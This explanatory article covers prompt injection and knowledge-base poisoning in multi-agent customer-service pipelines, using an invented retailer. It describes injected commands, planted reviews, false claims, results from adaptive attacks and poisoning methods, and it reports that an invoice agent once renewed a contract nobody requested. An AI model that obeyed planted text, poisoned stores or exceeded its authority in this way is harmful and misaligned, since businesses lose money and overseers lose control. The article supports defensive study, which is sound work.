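# Security risks in enterprise pipelines where customer-facing AI agents delegate to specialist agents and tools

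## How a customer-facing agent pipeline works

Many companies now answer customers with software built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. On its own, the model can explain a returns policy but cannot issue a refund. To let it do such work, companies connect it to their order records, payment systems and email, and they often divide the job among several such programs. The text these programs take in comes from many people, including customers, employees, suppliers and sometimes strangers. A sentence that one person writes in one place may therefore change what a more powerful program does elsewhere, depending largely on how the parts of the system connect.

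### A model in a loop

In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent has three components: a model, tools (ordinary software that the model can set in motion) and written instructions. OpenAI reserves the word for systems in which the model steers the course of the work, so a simple chatbot that answers one question at a time does not count. An agent works in a loop:

1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles one input text from the company's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far.
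2. The model produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up order 5512".
3. The harness passes a tool call to the software concerned, which does the lookup and returns a result.
4. The harness adds the result to the input text and runs the model again.

The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, when it calls a tool reserved for final answers, when an error occurs, or when the run reaches its maximum number of turns.

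A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only this text to work from. It keeps no memory of the previous run, so it can refer to what a customer wrote a minute ago only because the harness put those words in again. The company's instructions, the customer's complaint and a database result all sit in the same window, separated only weakly by markers. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that models cannot reliably tell a developer's instructions from hostile user input. Prompt injection, in which a model treats planted text as an instruction, exploits this weakness.

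A tool call is only text until the harness acts on it, so ordinary software can check the call first and, for instance, refuse a payment above a fixed sum. However, someone has to build that check. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a harness does not by itself isolate an agent from the systems around it.

### How tools reach the model

A model can call a tool only if its context window contains a description of that tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for supplying these descriptions and transmitting the calls. Its documentation, Model Context Protocol (2026), distinguishes the host, which is the AI application, from the servers, which are programs that offer tools or data. Inside the host, a separate client component manages the connection to each server.

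The client requests a list of tools, and for each tool the server returns a name, a prose description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges the tools from all its servers into one registry for the model. When the model writes a call, the host routes it to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. Whoever runs a server therefore writes both the description the model reads before a call and the result it reads afterward. The descriptions can change while the system is running. A server can notify subscribed clients that its tools have changed, and the clients then typically fetch the new list.

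The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, so each request stands alone. A server that needs to track something between calls can issue a short identifier, called a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The announcement of that version reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This figure shows heavy use by developers, but it is a rough measure of how far companies have adopted agents, because one company's automated systems can download the same kit thousands of times and many of the agents involved never deal with customers.

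### From one agent to several

A pipeline is a set of agents and tools that handle one request by passing work or results to one another. The front agent deals with the customer and delegates tasks to specialist agents, each with a narrow job and its own tools.

OpenAI advises companies to get as much as they can out of one agent before adding more. Its guide gives two reasons to split work among several agents: instructions that contain too many conditions, and tools that are too similar. Some systems can handle more than 15 clearly distinct tools, while others have trouble with fewer than 10 that overlap. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* adds isolation as a reason, since a specialist can have capabilities and policies that the other agents lack. It also warns that splitting too early creates more points that require approval.

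An orchestrator splits a request, assigns the parts to agents and combines their results. In Amazon's Bedrock service, which Unit 42 studied, the orchestrator is called the supervisor. Bedrock also offers a cheaper arrangement in which a router sends simple requests straight to one specialist, which answers the user without the supervisor's involvement. The router passes complicated or ambiguous requests to the supervisor. A customer's wording can therefore affect which agents handle a request.

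Agents in a pipeline usually share some stored text. A knowledge base is a store of documents that agents search, and the harness places the matching passages in the model's context window. Shared memory holds notes, summaries or plans from earlier work, and an agent may read them long after the conversation that produced them.

### Two kinds of handoff

A handoff is a message in which one agent gives another a task, context or a result. Engineers use the word for two arrangements that have different consequences.

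In a transferring handoff, the specialist takes over the conversation and answers the customer itself. The front agent makes the transfer by calling a tool, which might be named "transfer_to_refund_agent", as in OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the manual for this feature of its software kit. By default, the specialist sees the entire earlier conversation, though a developer can add a filter that removes parts of it. *Multi Agent*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar default in Inspect, the institute's framework for testing AI systems. However, Inspect removes the system messages, which hold each agent's standing instructions and might confuse the next agent.

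In a call-and-wait handoff, the orchestrator uses the specialist as a tool. It writes a request, waits for the answer and remains responsible for replying to the customer. The specialist often sees only this request, so it works from the orchestrator model's interpretation of the customer's words instead of the exact words it would receive in a transfer.

Agents from different suppliers need a common format for delegating tasks, usually Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is the unit of work, a message carries text or data, and an artifact is what the task produces. By default, the delegating agent waits until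 the task finishes or pauses for more input or authorisation.

MCP connects an agent to tools, and A2A connects it to other agents. The practical difference for security is how much the caller can see. A tool comes with a schema of its inputs, but an agent reached over A2A does not expose its tools, memory, model or plans. The caller must judge that agent by its agent card, the progress of the task and the result.

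### An invented retailer

The following online retailer does not exist. Its pipeline has five agents:

- The front agent talks to customers and acts as orchestrator. It has no tools that move money.
- The policy agent searches the knowledge base.
- The orders agent reads customer records.
- The refunds agent may refund up to $200 without approval. Above that, an employee must agree.
- The messaging agent sends email.

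The front agent calls the specialists and waits for their answers. It also updates shared case notes after each contact, and both it and the refunds agent read these notes.

Suppose an honest customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, gives the order number and requests a refund. The front agent sends the policy agent a question about damaged goods. The policy agent searches the knowledge base, finds three passages and replies that customers can get a refund within 30 days. The front agent then sends the order number to the orders agent, which looks up the record and replies that the kettle cost $48 and arrived six days ago.

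The front agent then sends the refunds agent the order number and the refund amount of $48, and reports that the item was damaged and the refund satisfies the policy. The refunds agent makes a tool call to the payment software, which checks that the amount is no more than $200, pays the refund and returns a confirmation. The messaging agent emails a receipt at the front agent's request. The front agent adds a summary to the case notes and tells the customer that the money is on its way.

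Each model also reads its own instructions and tool descriptions, which come from the retailer's staff or the tool's supplier. The five models' other inputs are as follows.

| Agent | Text in its context window | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Front agent | The customer's message | The customer, someone using the customer's account, or the author of any text the customer pasted in |
| Front agent | Case notes from earlier contacts | The front agent's model, drawing on what the customer wrote then |
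| Front agent | The specialists' answers | The specialists' models, drawing on everything they read |
| Policy agent | The question about damaged goods | The front agent's model, drawing on the customer's message |
| Policy agent | Three passages from the knowledge base | Staff, suppliers, or the public if the store includes reviews or forum posts |
| Orders agent | The order number and request | The front agent's model, copying from the customer |
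| Orders agent | The order record | The retailer's software (price, date), the customer (name, delivery instructions), the courier (delivery remarks) |
| Refunds agent | The request to refund $48 | The front agent's model, combining the customer's message with the answers on policy and the order |
| Refunds agent | Case notes | The front agent's model, drawing on earlier messages |
| Refunds agent | The payment confirmation | The payment company's software |
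| Messaging agent | The request to send a receipt | The front agent's model |
| Messaging agent | The delivery report | The mail software, or the recipient's mail server |

The refunds agent, the only agent that can pay, never sees the customer's message. The crack in the kettle is only the customer's claim, but by the time it reaches the refunds agent it looks like a finding by the retailer's own system. A transferring handoff would have shown the refunds agent the customer's original words, making the origin of the claim clearer but also letting a dishonest customer write directly to the agent that pays.

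### Trust boundaries and attackers

A trust boundary is a point where text or a request passes from a party with less authority to a component that can act on it. The retailer's pipeline has trust boundaries where the customer's message enters the front agent, where documents reach the policy agent, and where fields filled in by customers or couriers reach the orders agent. The handoff to the refunds agent is another, because text passed there triggers a payment. The case notes are also a boundary, since a sentence entered today may influence a refund next month. The messaging agent sends text out of the pipeline, and the risk is that this text contains private information.

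Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use similar crossings to organise *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. The review, led from Johns Hopkins University, also audits how researchers test such systems. The transitions they distinguish include admitting outside material, passing messages, carrying stored state forward and transferring authority. They count participants as separate agents if others can address them individually and their outputs can affect one another, regardless of how many models are involved. All five of the retailer's agents could run on the same model and the boundaries between them would remain.

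Valid credentials can get an agent across a boundary, but they do not establish what it is authorized to do there. OpenAI's security guide gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract. Similarly, the retailer's $200 limit blocks large refunds but does not check whether a customer is owed a small one.

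Yang and colleagues sort attackers by where they start:

- An external attacker controls content or services outside the pipeline. For the retailer this could be a stranger whose product review ends up in the knowledge base.
- A user-level attacker works through the ordinary interface, as any customer can. Unit 42 assumed no more than this in its tests on Bedrock.
- A member attacker controls one or more of the participating agents. If the retailer rented its messaging agent from another company, somebody who broke into that company would hold this position.
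- An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the router or the store of case notes.

Attackers who start from the same position can do different amounts of damage. One external attacker may be able to post a single review, while another may be able to rewrite a supplier's whole manual. Yang and colleagues therefore want any threat description to state what the attacker can alter, for how long, and whom or what the defence protects.

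The customer is on this list but is also the person the pipeline exists to serve, so the retailer cannot simply treat customers' messages as hostile. A customer who requests a refund is trying to make the pipeline do something by writing to it, and an honest request can match a fraudulent one word for word. Logging in ties a message to an account, but it doesn't show whether the account holder is lying or someone else has taken over the account. The retailer can still separate what customers may decide from what they may not. Customers may ask for refunds on their own orders, but nothing they write entitles them to another customer's records, or to $500 without an employee's approval.

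## Semantic manipulation: attacks made of meaning

Semantic manipulation is any attack that changes what an agent does through the meaning of text it reads. For example, a stranger might plant a command in a product review, or a customer might lie about a cracked kettle. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or malicious code. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agents that operate web browsers, uses the same term but concentrates on instructions that attackers embed in comments, forum posts and advertisements. Text that contains no instructions can also manipulate an agent, which matters to a retailer because refunds depend on what customers say happened.

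### Commands, lies and selective truths

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the agent directly. A customer might tell the retailer's front agent that head office has suspended the refund rules for the day and that the agent must approve whatever he asks for. The attack works if the model mistakes this for an instruction from the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, also calls such attempts violations of the instruction hierarchy, because the user is trying to override the developer's higher-ranking instructions.

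In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in something the agent will read, without contacting the agent directly. A stranger could post a kettle review containing a sentence that tells AI agents to say every kettle qualifies for a refund. The review enters the knowledge base, and weeks later the policy agent retrieves it while answering a question about another customer's kettle. Sites where users can edit much of the content give attackers many places to put such instructions, which is why *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on copies of six of them, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn.

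An attacker can mislead agents with a false claim that contains no instruction the model should ignore. Suppose a customer writes that an intact kettle arrived cracked and requests a refund as an honest customer would. The agents then handle the request the way the retailer wants them to handle cracked kettles. *AgentLSD* (2026), which tests AI agents that do security work, includes "false authority" and "false validation" among its five families of trap. It plants one trap at a time in a website's normal responses and runs the same task without the trap for comparison.

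False data can also be technical. Browser agents typically number the elements of a web page in order, so an attacker can predict which number a button will get. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes how attackers can exploit this by forging data that the agent trusts. In three products (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser), an attacker could choose what the agent clicked, even when the user had only asked for a summary of product reviews.

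The hardest form to catch is a true but misleading selection of facts. Suppose the customer writes that the kettle has stopped working and that it arrived six days ago. Both statements are true, and the order record confirms the date, but he leaves out that he dropped it. Checking each statement against the record would reveal nothing wrong.

These forms can combine, and the resulting attack may not look like a different task. In its review of earlier research, *LoginTrap* (2026) describes attacks that use deceptive page design or social pressure as well as explicit commands, and others that change one detail of a legitimate action. At the retailer, an attacker could raise a genuine refund from $48 to $148, still under the refunds agent's $200 limit.

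### Jailbreaks, SQL injection and human clerks

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user working against the intent of the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a third party working against the intent of the user. This distinction suits a personal assistant better than a retailer's agent, where the user is a customer and may be the attacker. It is more useful for the retailer to distinguish attacks by their goal. A jailbreaker typically wants material that the model has been trained to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Someone who injects a command into the retailer's pipeline wants an action that would be ordinary if the right person had asked for it, such as a $48 refund. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this, because the refund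 is not harmful in itself.

The comparison with SQL injection is more tempting and, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dangerous. Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and poorly written software passes it to the database, which runs it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's entry separately so that the database can never interpret the entry as a command.

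David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, that no such remedy exists for language models. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. A developer can label the customer's message as data, but the label is just more text in the model's input. David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks the owner of a language model can only make misuse rarer and less damaging, mainly through limits that ordinary software enforces. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining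 risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

A false claim can fool an AI agent much as it fools a shop clerk, who will also refund a kettle she believes arrived cracked. But a clerk will ignore a product review that orders all staff to issue refunds, because she knows that reviewers don't give her orders. An agent has to infer this from the text. A clerk also remembers the man who came in yesterday with the same story, which an agent can do only if the case notes mention him. Tricking one clerk does not trick the others, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 points out that a single injection in a public web page can compromise any agent that processes the page.

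### Why filtering cannot fully solve the problem

David C puts his conclusion cautiously: there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. A stricter argument against relying on filters has three premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.
2. The model decides what to do by the meaning of the text, so an attack can take any wording that carries the meaning.
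3. Harmful and honest requests can have the same wording.

If all three premises are true, no filter based only on the text can stop every harmful request and let every honest one through. There is a serious objection to each premise, and the experiments by Nasr and colleagues are relevant to all of them.

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates (the share of attempts that reach a stated attacker goal) near zero, but they had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or generic automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries a wording, sees how the target responds and revises it with the defence in mind. The attackers included programs that learned from a score after each try, programs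 that mutated and selected wordings, and more than 500 people in an online competition.

| How the defence works | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt, such as marking trusted text or repeating the user's task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%. RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign: 96%. Circuit Breakers: 100%. StruQ: success in every case tested |
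| A separate detector that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker does not know about | MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design. Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

The results show that the near-zero success rates originally reported came largely from weak attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching allowed as few as 1% of the attacks from a standard list, but more than 95% once the attacker could adapt. The results do not rank the defences, because RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks and the tests differed from one defence to the next. They also do not predict how often a real attack on a retailer would succeed. The researchers assumed attackers with a great deal of computing power, and against the detectors they let the attacker see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger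 posting a kettle review could not see.

**One channel.** The objection to the first premise is that a model can learn to rank its sources even though they all arrive as text. Developers train models to put the company's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a retrieved document. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranking instructions and 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none.

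This seems to contradict the results in the table, where training failed badly. Different training methods may explain the discrepancy. The defences in the table were trained largely on attacks prepared in advance, and in most attempts the automated attacker got past them by imitating a system-level message. According to Nasr and colleagues, in image recognition only training that generates new attacks throughout has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI trains Astra in roughly this way, against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. However, it also uses GPT-Red for the internal tests above, so their results may be less informative about attackers who work differently.

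Premise 1 is therefore true, but a shared channel only rules out a guaranteed separation with current models. They could still learn a very good one. Ranking sources also only determines whose orders an agent should follow. The policy agent should not follow orders in a document about refunds, but it has to rely on the document's content, because it searched for the document to get that content.

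A list of forbidden phrases is useless against an attacker who can rephrase without limit, as David C notes. A classifier is itself a trained model and can judge by meaning, but the four detectors in the table did this and all performed badly. Many of the texts that got past them read like routine office notices. The retailer's knowledge base contains plenty of real notices, such as a supplier's note that staff must log returns under a new code, so a detector strict enough to block the imitations would also block many of the real ones.

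MELON detects attacks by checking the model's behaviour rather than the wording of the text. It runs the model once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same tool results. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, MELON attributes them to the tool results rather than the user. An attacker who knows this can write text that takes effect only in the run with the user's request, and the researchers found such texts using a search program.

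Classifiers still stop many attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, Anthropic reports that improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% against an attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment. The company now inspects tool results before the model acts on them and, in some products, also checks dangerous outgoing tool calls. It argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers could also beat combined detectors, but the filters they combined all read incoming or outgoing text. A check on the tool call itself is more likely to be independent, since it can block a $500 refund even when the text that led to it looks harmless.

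More capable models may detect attacks that simpler filters miss, such as a product review that contains instructions or a customer's story that conflicts with his order record. But greater capability alone does not reliably improve detection. On a benchmark described below, Anthropic found GPT-5.6 Sol about as easy to attack as its predecessor GPT-5.5, with attack success rates of 20.0% and 20.8%. The smaller models in the same family did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%, so capability probably helps somewhat.

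Improvements of this kind cannot overcome the third premise when the attack is a false claim. If an honest customer and a liar send the same message, a filter that sees only the text must approve both refunds or reject both. To tell whose kettle is really cracked, the retailer needs a photograph, a returned parcel or a pattern across a customer's earlier claims.

The argument is conclusive for lies but only strong for injected commands. An injected command usually differs from honest text in some way that a model could learn to detect, and nobody has shown that perfect detection is impossible. The people who build the defences don't expect to achieve it soon. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem one solves and moves on from.

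### Current models and the number of attempts

Developers now publish much lower attack success rates than those in the 2025 experiments. These rates are hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because an attacker who fails can usually try again. The table below draws on Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's September 2026 card for Astra, and a VentureBeat report on Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. All the Claude models used extended thinking, which lets a model write out its reasoning before it acts.

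| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Added safeguards | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark (1,130 attacks) | 15 | No | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 15 | Possibly, as publicly available | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark (1,810 attacks) | 15 | Yes | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 15 | Not stated | 27.0% | OpenAI |
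| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | No | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer screen | 200 per scenario | No | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 200 | No | 78.6% | VentureBeat |

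The first four rows come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, which collected attacks from people competing to make agents steal data, destroy it, compromise systems or move money. Opus 5's apparent fourfold advantage over Astra in robustness is unreliable because the two developers used different selections of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both cards, scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other. Astra was also tested with added safeguards and Opus 5 without them. We can conclude only that both models improved greatly on their predecessors and that Opus 5 probably has the better result.

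The coding rows show why a tiny percentage can still be a problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.56% and *n* at 200, that chance is 67%, so at least one attempt should have succeeded in about 27 of the 40 scenarios. Only 13 scenarios had a success, which means that successes were concentrated in some scenarios while others had none. A company that deploys the model does not know in advance which kind its own pipeline resembles. Added safeguards do not always help. For Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, they barely changed the share of successful attempts (0.45% without them, 0.41% with them), and attempts succeeded in more scenarios with them (11) than without (8). That may be chance, given how rare the successes were.

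Results also vary with the agent's setting. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6, which often failed to resist attacks when operating a screen, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in a web browser across 129 scenarios. That result is impressive, but the developer was testing its own software, and a score of zero on a finite test can't rule out attacks that nobody tried. The Gray Swan attacks are also a fixed set. In the coding test, the attacking program had practised on earlier models but not on Opus 5, which makes it weaker than the adaptive attackers of Nasr and colleagues.

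In other respects these tests are harsher than real life. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot practise on the system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. How much this protects the retailer depends on the attacker's starting point. A customer talking to the front agent sees a reply after each try and can adjust his wording, whereas a stranger who posts a review may never learn whether any agent read it. Failed attempts also leave traces, so David C advises companies to log tool calls and investigate the ones that fail.

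None of the figures in the table measure how often an agent believes a lie. Anthropic defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, and the Gray Swan benchmark also tests planted instructions. A refunds agent running on a model with a perfect score could still refund customers who falsely claim that their kettles are cracked.

### Injections on the public web

In April 2026 Google published a study of prompt injection outside the laboratory. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. They first looked for well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and finally reviewed the results by hand. The later steps were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless, many of them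 in research papers and articles about prompt injection. A detector that screens text before it reaches the retailer's policy agent would also have to distinguish attacks from harmless text containing the same phrases.

Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners had hidden pranks, such as an instruction to change the tone of the AI's replies. Others wanted to add context to AI summaries of their pages or to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. Several businesses had planted text to make AI assistants recommend them over their competitors. This last group is the most relevant to a retailer because its suppliers have the same motive when they write product descriptions.

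Google found only a few attempts to steal data and some that would delete the files on a user's machine. These were crude, and most looked like experiments or pranks by individuals, without the more advanced methods that researchers had already published. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects such attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

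Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered this study and one by the security company Forcepoint, describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps. Google's figures aren't enough to tell whether that is right, because they give the increase but not the share of pages affected, and the number could still be very small after a 32% rise. However, the search probably missed a good deal. Common Crawl contains little social media and nothing behind a login, and a search that starts from known phrases will miss unusual wordings. It would also miss a fake review that merely states something false, since such a review contains no instruction.

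## Knowledge bases: when retrieved text carries the attack

A fake product review can affect a refund only if the policy agent reads it. For each question, search software gives the agent only a few passages from the knowledge base. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### How a passage reaches the model

1. Before any customer writes in, software cuts each document into passages of perhaps a hundred words.
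2. An embedding model, a small trained model, turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When the policy agent sends a query, an embedding model turns it into a vector too.
4. The software calculates a similarity score between the query and every passage. If both vectors have length 1, the score is *q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*t*ₙ, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two vectors are identical.
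5. The *k* passages with the highest scores go into the model's context window with the question.

None of these steps checks who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

Suppose the policy agent searches with *k* = 3 for the rule on refunding a kettle that arrived damaged. A stranger has posted a review stating that the retailer refunds damaged kettles for a year. The scores below are invented.

| Passage | Similarity | Rank without the review | Rank with the review |
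|---|---|---|---|
| Planted review: damaged kettles are refundable for a year | 0.91 | – | 1 |
| Help page: how to report a kettle that arrived damaged | 0.86 | 1 | 2 |
| Supplier's note: common kinds of damage to kettles | 0.83 | 2 | 3 |
| Refund policy: goods damaged in transit, 30 days | 0.79 | 3 | 4 |
| Care guide: how to descale a kettle | 0.52 | 4 | 5 |

The real policy scores fairly low because it covers goods of every kind and never mentions kettles. It would take the last of the three retrieval places, but the review pushes it down to fourth, so the 30-day limit never reaches the model. The false time limit is then the only one in the context window, and nothing there contradicts it.

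To push a passage of rank *r* out of the top *k*, an attacker needs *k* − *r* + 1 planted passages that outscore it. In this example the attacker needs only one, but would have needed three if the refund policy had ranked first. A planted passage can still do harm when it pushes out nothing important, because the model then has to choose between two answers.

Real margins can be just as narrow. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, added one false rule to a base of 60 rules for military drones and robots, also with *k* = 3. For one command, the false rule scored 0.8436 and the best genuine rule 0.8315. The false rule reached the context window for 17 of 20 test commands, but this figure doesn't measure how often it changed the decision. The attacker also knew which embedding model the system used.

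### Getting retrieved and getting believed

Research on knowledge-base poisoning largely starts from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). According to the paper, a planted passage works only if the search returns it and the model then gives the attacker's answer. The passages in the study therefore had two parts, one that resembled the question so that the search would return it, and one that plausibly asserted the false answer so that the model would repeat it.

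Neither part is enough alone. The search always returned texts that only repeated the question, but these produced the attacker's answer for just 3% of questions. Texts optimised only to steer the model produced that answer for 2%, because the search never returned them.

The researchers planted five passages with both parts for each of 100 questions in a store of 2,681,468 texts. With *k* = 5, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. These passages contained false claims but no instructions. When the researchers planted instructions instead, the success rate fell to 62%, partly because the search returned fewer of them.

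A bigger store of 21 million Wikipedia texts hardly helped, as the attack still succeeded for 95% of the same questions. A planted passage competes only with the few genuine passages closest to the question, so adding millions of irrelevant ones makes no difference. An agent that could search several times before answering did better, but the attack still succeeded for 52% to 72% of questions, depending on the question set.

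### Experiments with fewer passages and newer models

When the system retrieves five passages per question (*k* = 5), an attacker who plants five can make all the evidence false, but a stranger with one review can't. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore allowed the attacker only one passage per question, which dismisses the correct answer as out of date. They also checked how much genuine evidence such a passage has to overcome, and found that fewer than three of the top five passages were truly relevant for most of the 50 questions they examined.

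Two studies from late 2026 compare planting one passage with planting five. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) reuses the PoisonedRAG attack on two standard question sets, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, plants false values in a store of UK building rules and asks 150 questions about them.

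| Experiment | Passages in the store | Planted per question | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, NQ | 2,681,468 | 5 | 97% |
| Zou and colleagues, Wikipedia | 21,015,324 | 5 | 95% |
| Dahal and Xiong, NQ | 2,681,468 | 1 | 64% |
| Dahal and Xiong, NQ | 2,681,468 | 5 | 92% |
| Dahal and Xiong, HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 1 | 60% |
| Dahal and Xiong, HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 5 | 96% |
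| He, building rules | 850 | 1 | 11% to 16% |
| He, building rules | 850 | 5 | 22% to 27% |

All the rows except He's count an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply, even in a sentence that rejects it, which overstates the danger. On HotpotQA, 17 of 100 replies contained the attacker's answer with no passage planted. When Dahal and Xiong had a second model judge whether the reply endorsed the false answer, the rates for one planted passage fell to 42% on NQ and 35% on HotpotQA. Their main model, Llama-3-8B, is small and old. A model from the same family with nearly nine times as many parameters did about as badly, but it is also two years old.

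He's much lower rates have at least three possible explanations. An attack counted as successful only if the false value appeared, the correct one was missing and the system had not refused to answer. The model also received 20 passages at a time, so the planted ones appeared alongside the correct evidence and rarely replaced it. The model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also current. The thesis doesn't separate these effects. However, a single planted passage appeared among the cited sources every time, so retrieval was not the obstacle.

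The low rates also leave out much of the damage. With five planted passages, about 60% of the answers lacked the correct value, whether or not they gave the false one. A policy agent that can't state the refund window is of little use to the retailer, even if it never gives a false one.

The most worrying result comes from a small side experiment in which He planted fake notices that an official amendment had changed a rule. All 18 answers gave the false value as the current one. Many still counted as correct because they also mentioned the real value as the old rule. Shops change their refund policies, so a fake notice that the refund window is now 90 days would look ordinary in the retailer's knowledge base.

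An agent later in the pipeline can't rely on tone to spot errors caused by poisoned text. In the main experiment by He, poisoning reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but reduced the share of firmly worded answers by only 4.3 points.

### Who can write to the store

An attacker who wants a passage retrieved first has to get it into the searchable text. At a company like the retailer, several groups can do this:

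- Customers write reviews and support tickets. If the retailer makes old tickets searchable so that agents can learn from them, one customer's complaint becomes a source for another customer's answer.
- Suppliers write product descriptions and manuals, which may arrive through an automatic feed that no employee reads.
- Staff write the policies. Anyone who takes over an employee's account can edit the documents that the agents have most reason to trust.
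- The owners of outside websites can write to the pipeline if an agent fetches their pages during a task or the retailer copies them into its store.
- The agents write case summaries, which contain whatever customers told them.

A company can guard one of these routes and overlook another. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes flaws that the security company Rein Security says it found in a real shopping assistant. A classifier was meant to keep the assistant's chat to shopping topics, but the app's ordinary search field filtered text less strictly. The product comparison feature also fetched pages from outside websites, so the owner of such a page could supply text to the model. Rein says it combined these flaws with others to obtain the assistant's internal instructions and finally to run its own code on the system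 behind the assistant.

Rein says it found the flaws on 12 March 2026, told the retailer the next day, and found them still unfixed when it published its report on 16 July. That vendor report is the only source for this account, and outsiders would struggle to check its claims because Rein did not name the retailer. Rein had also set out to show that filters on a model's input and output are insufficient. Still, the mismatch between the two input fields is plausible, since a company that adds an agent to an existing app may not think of the old search box as a way to reach a model.

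### Text that survives into later sessions

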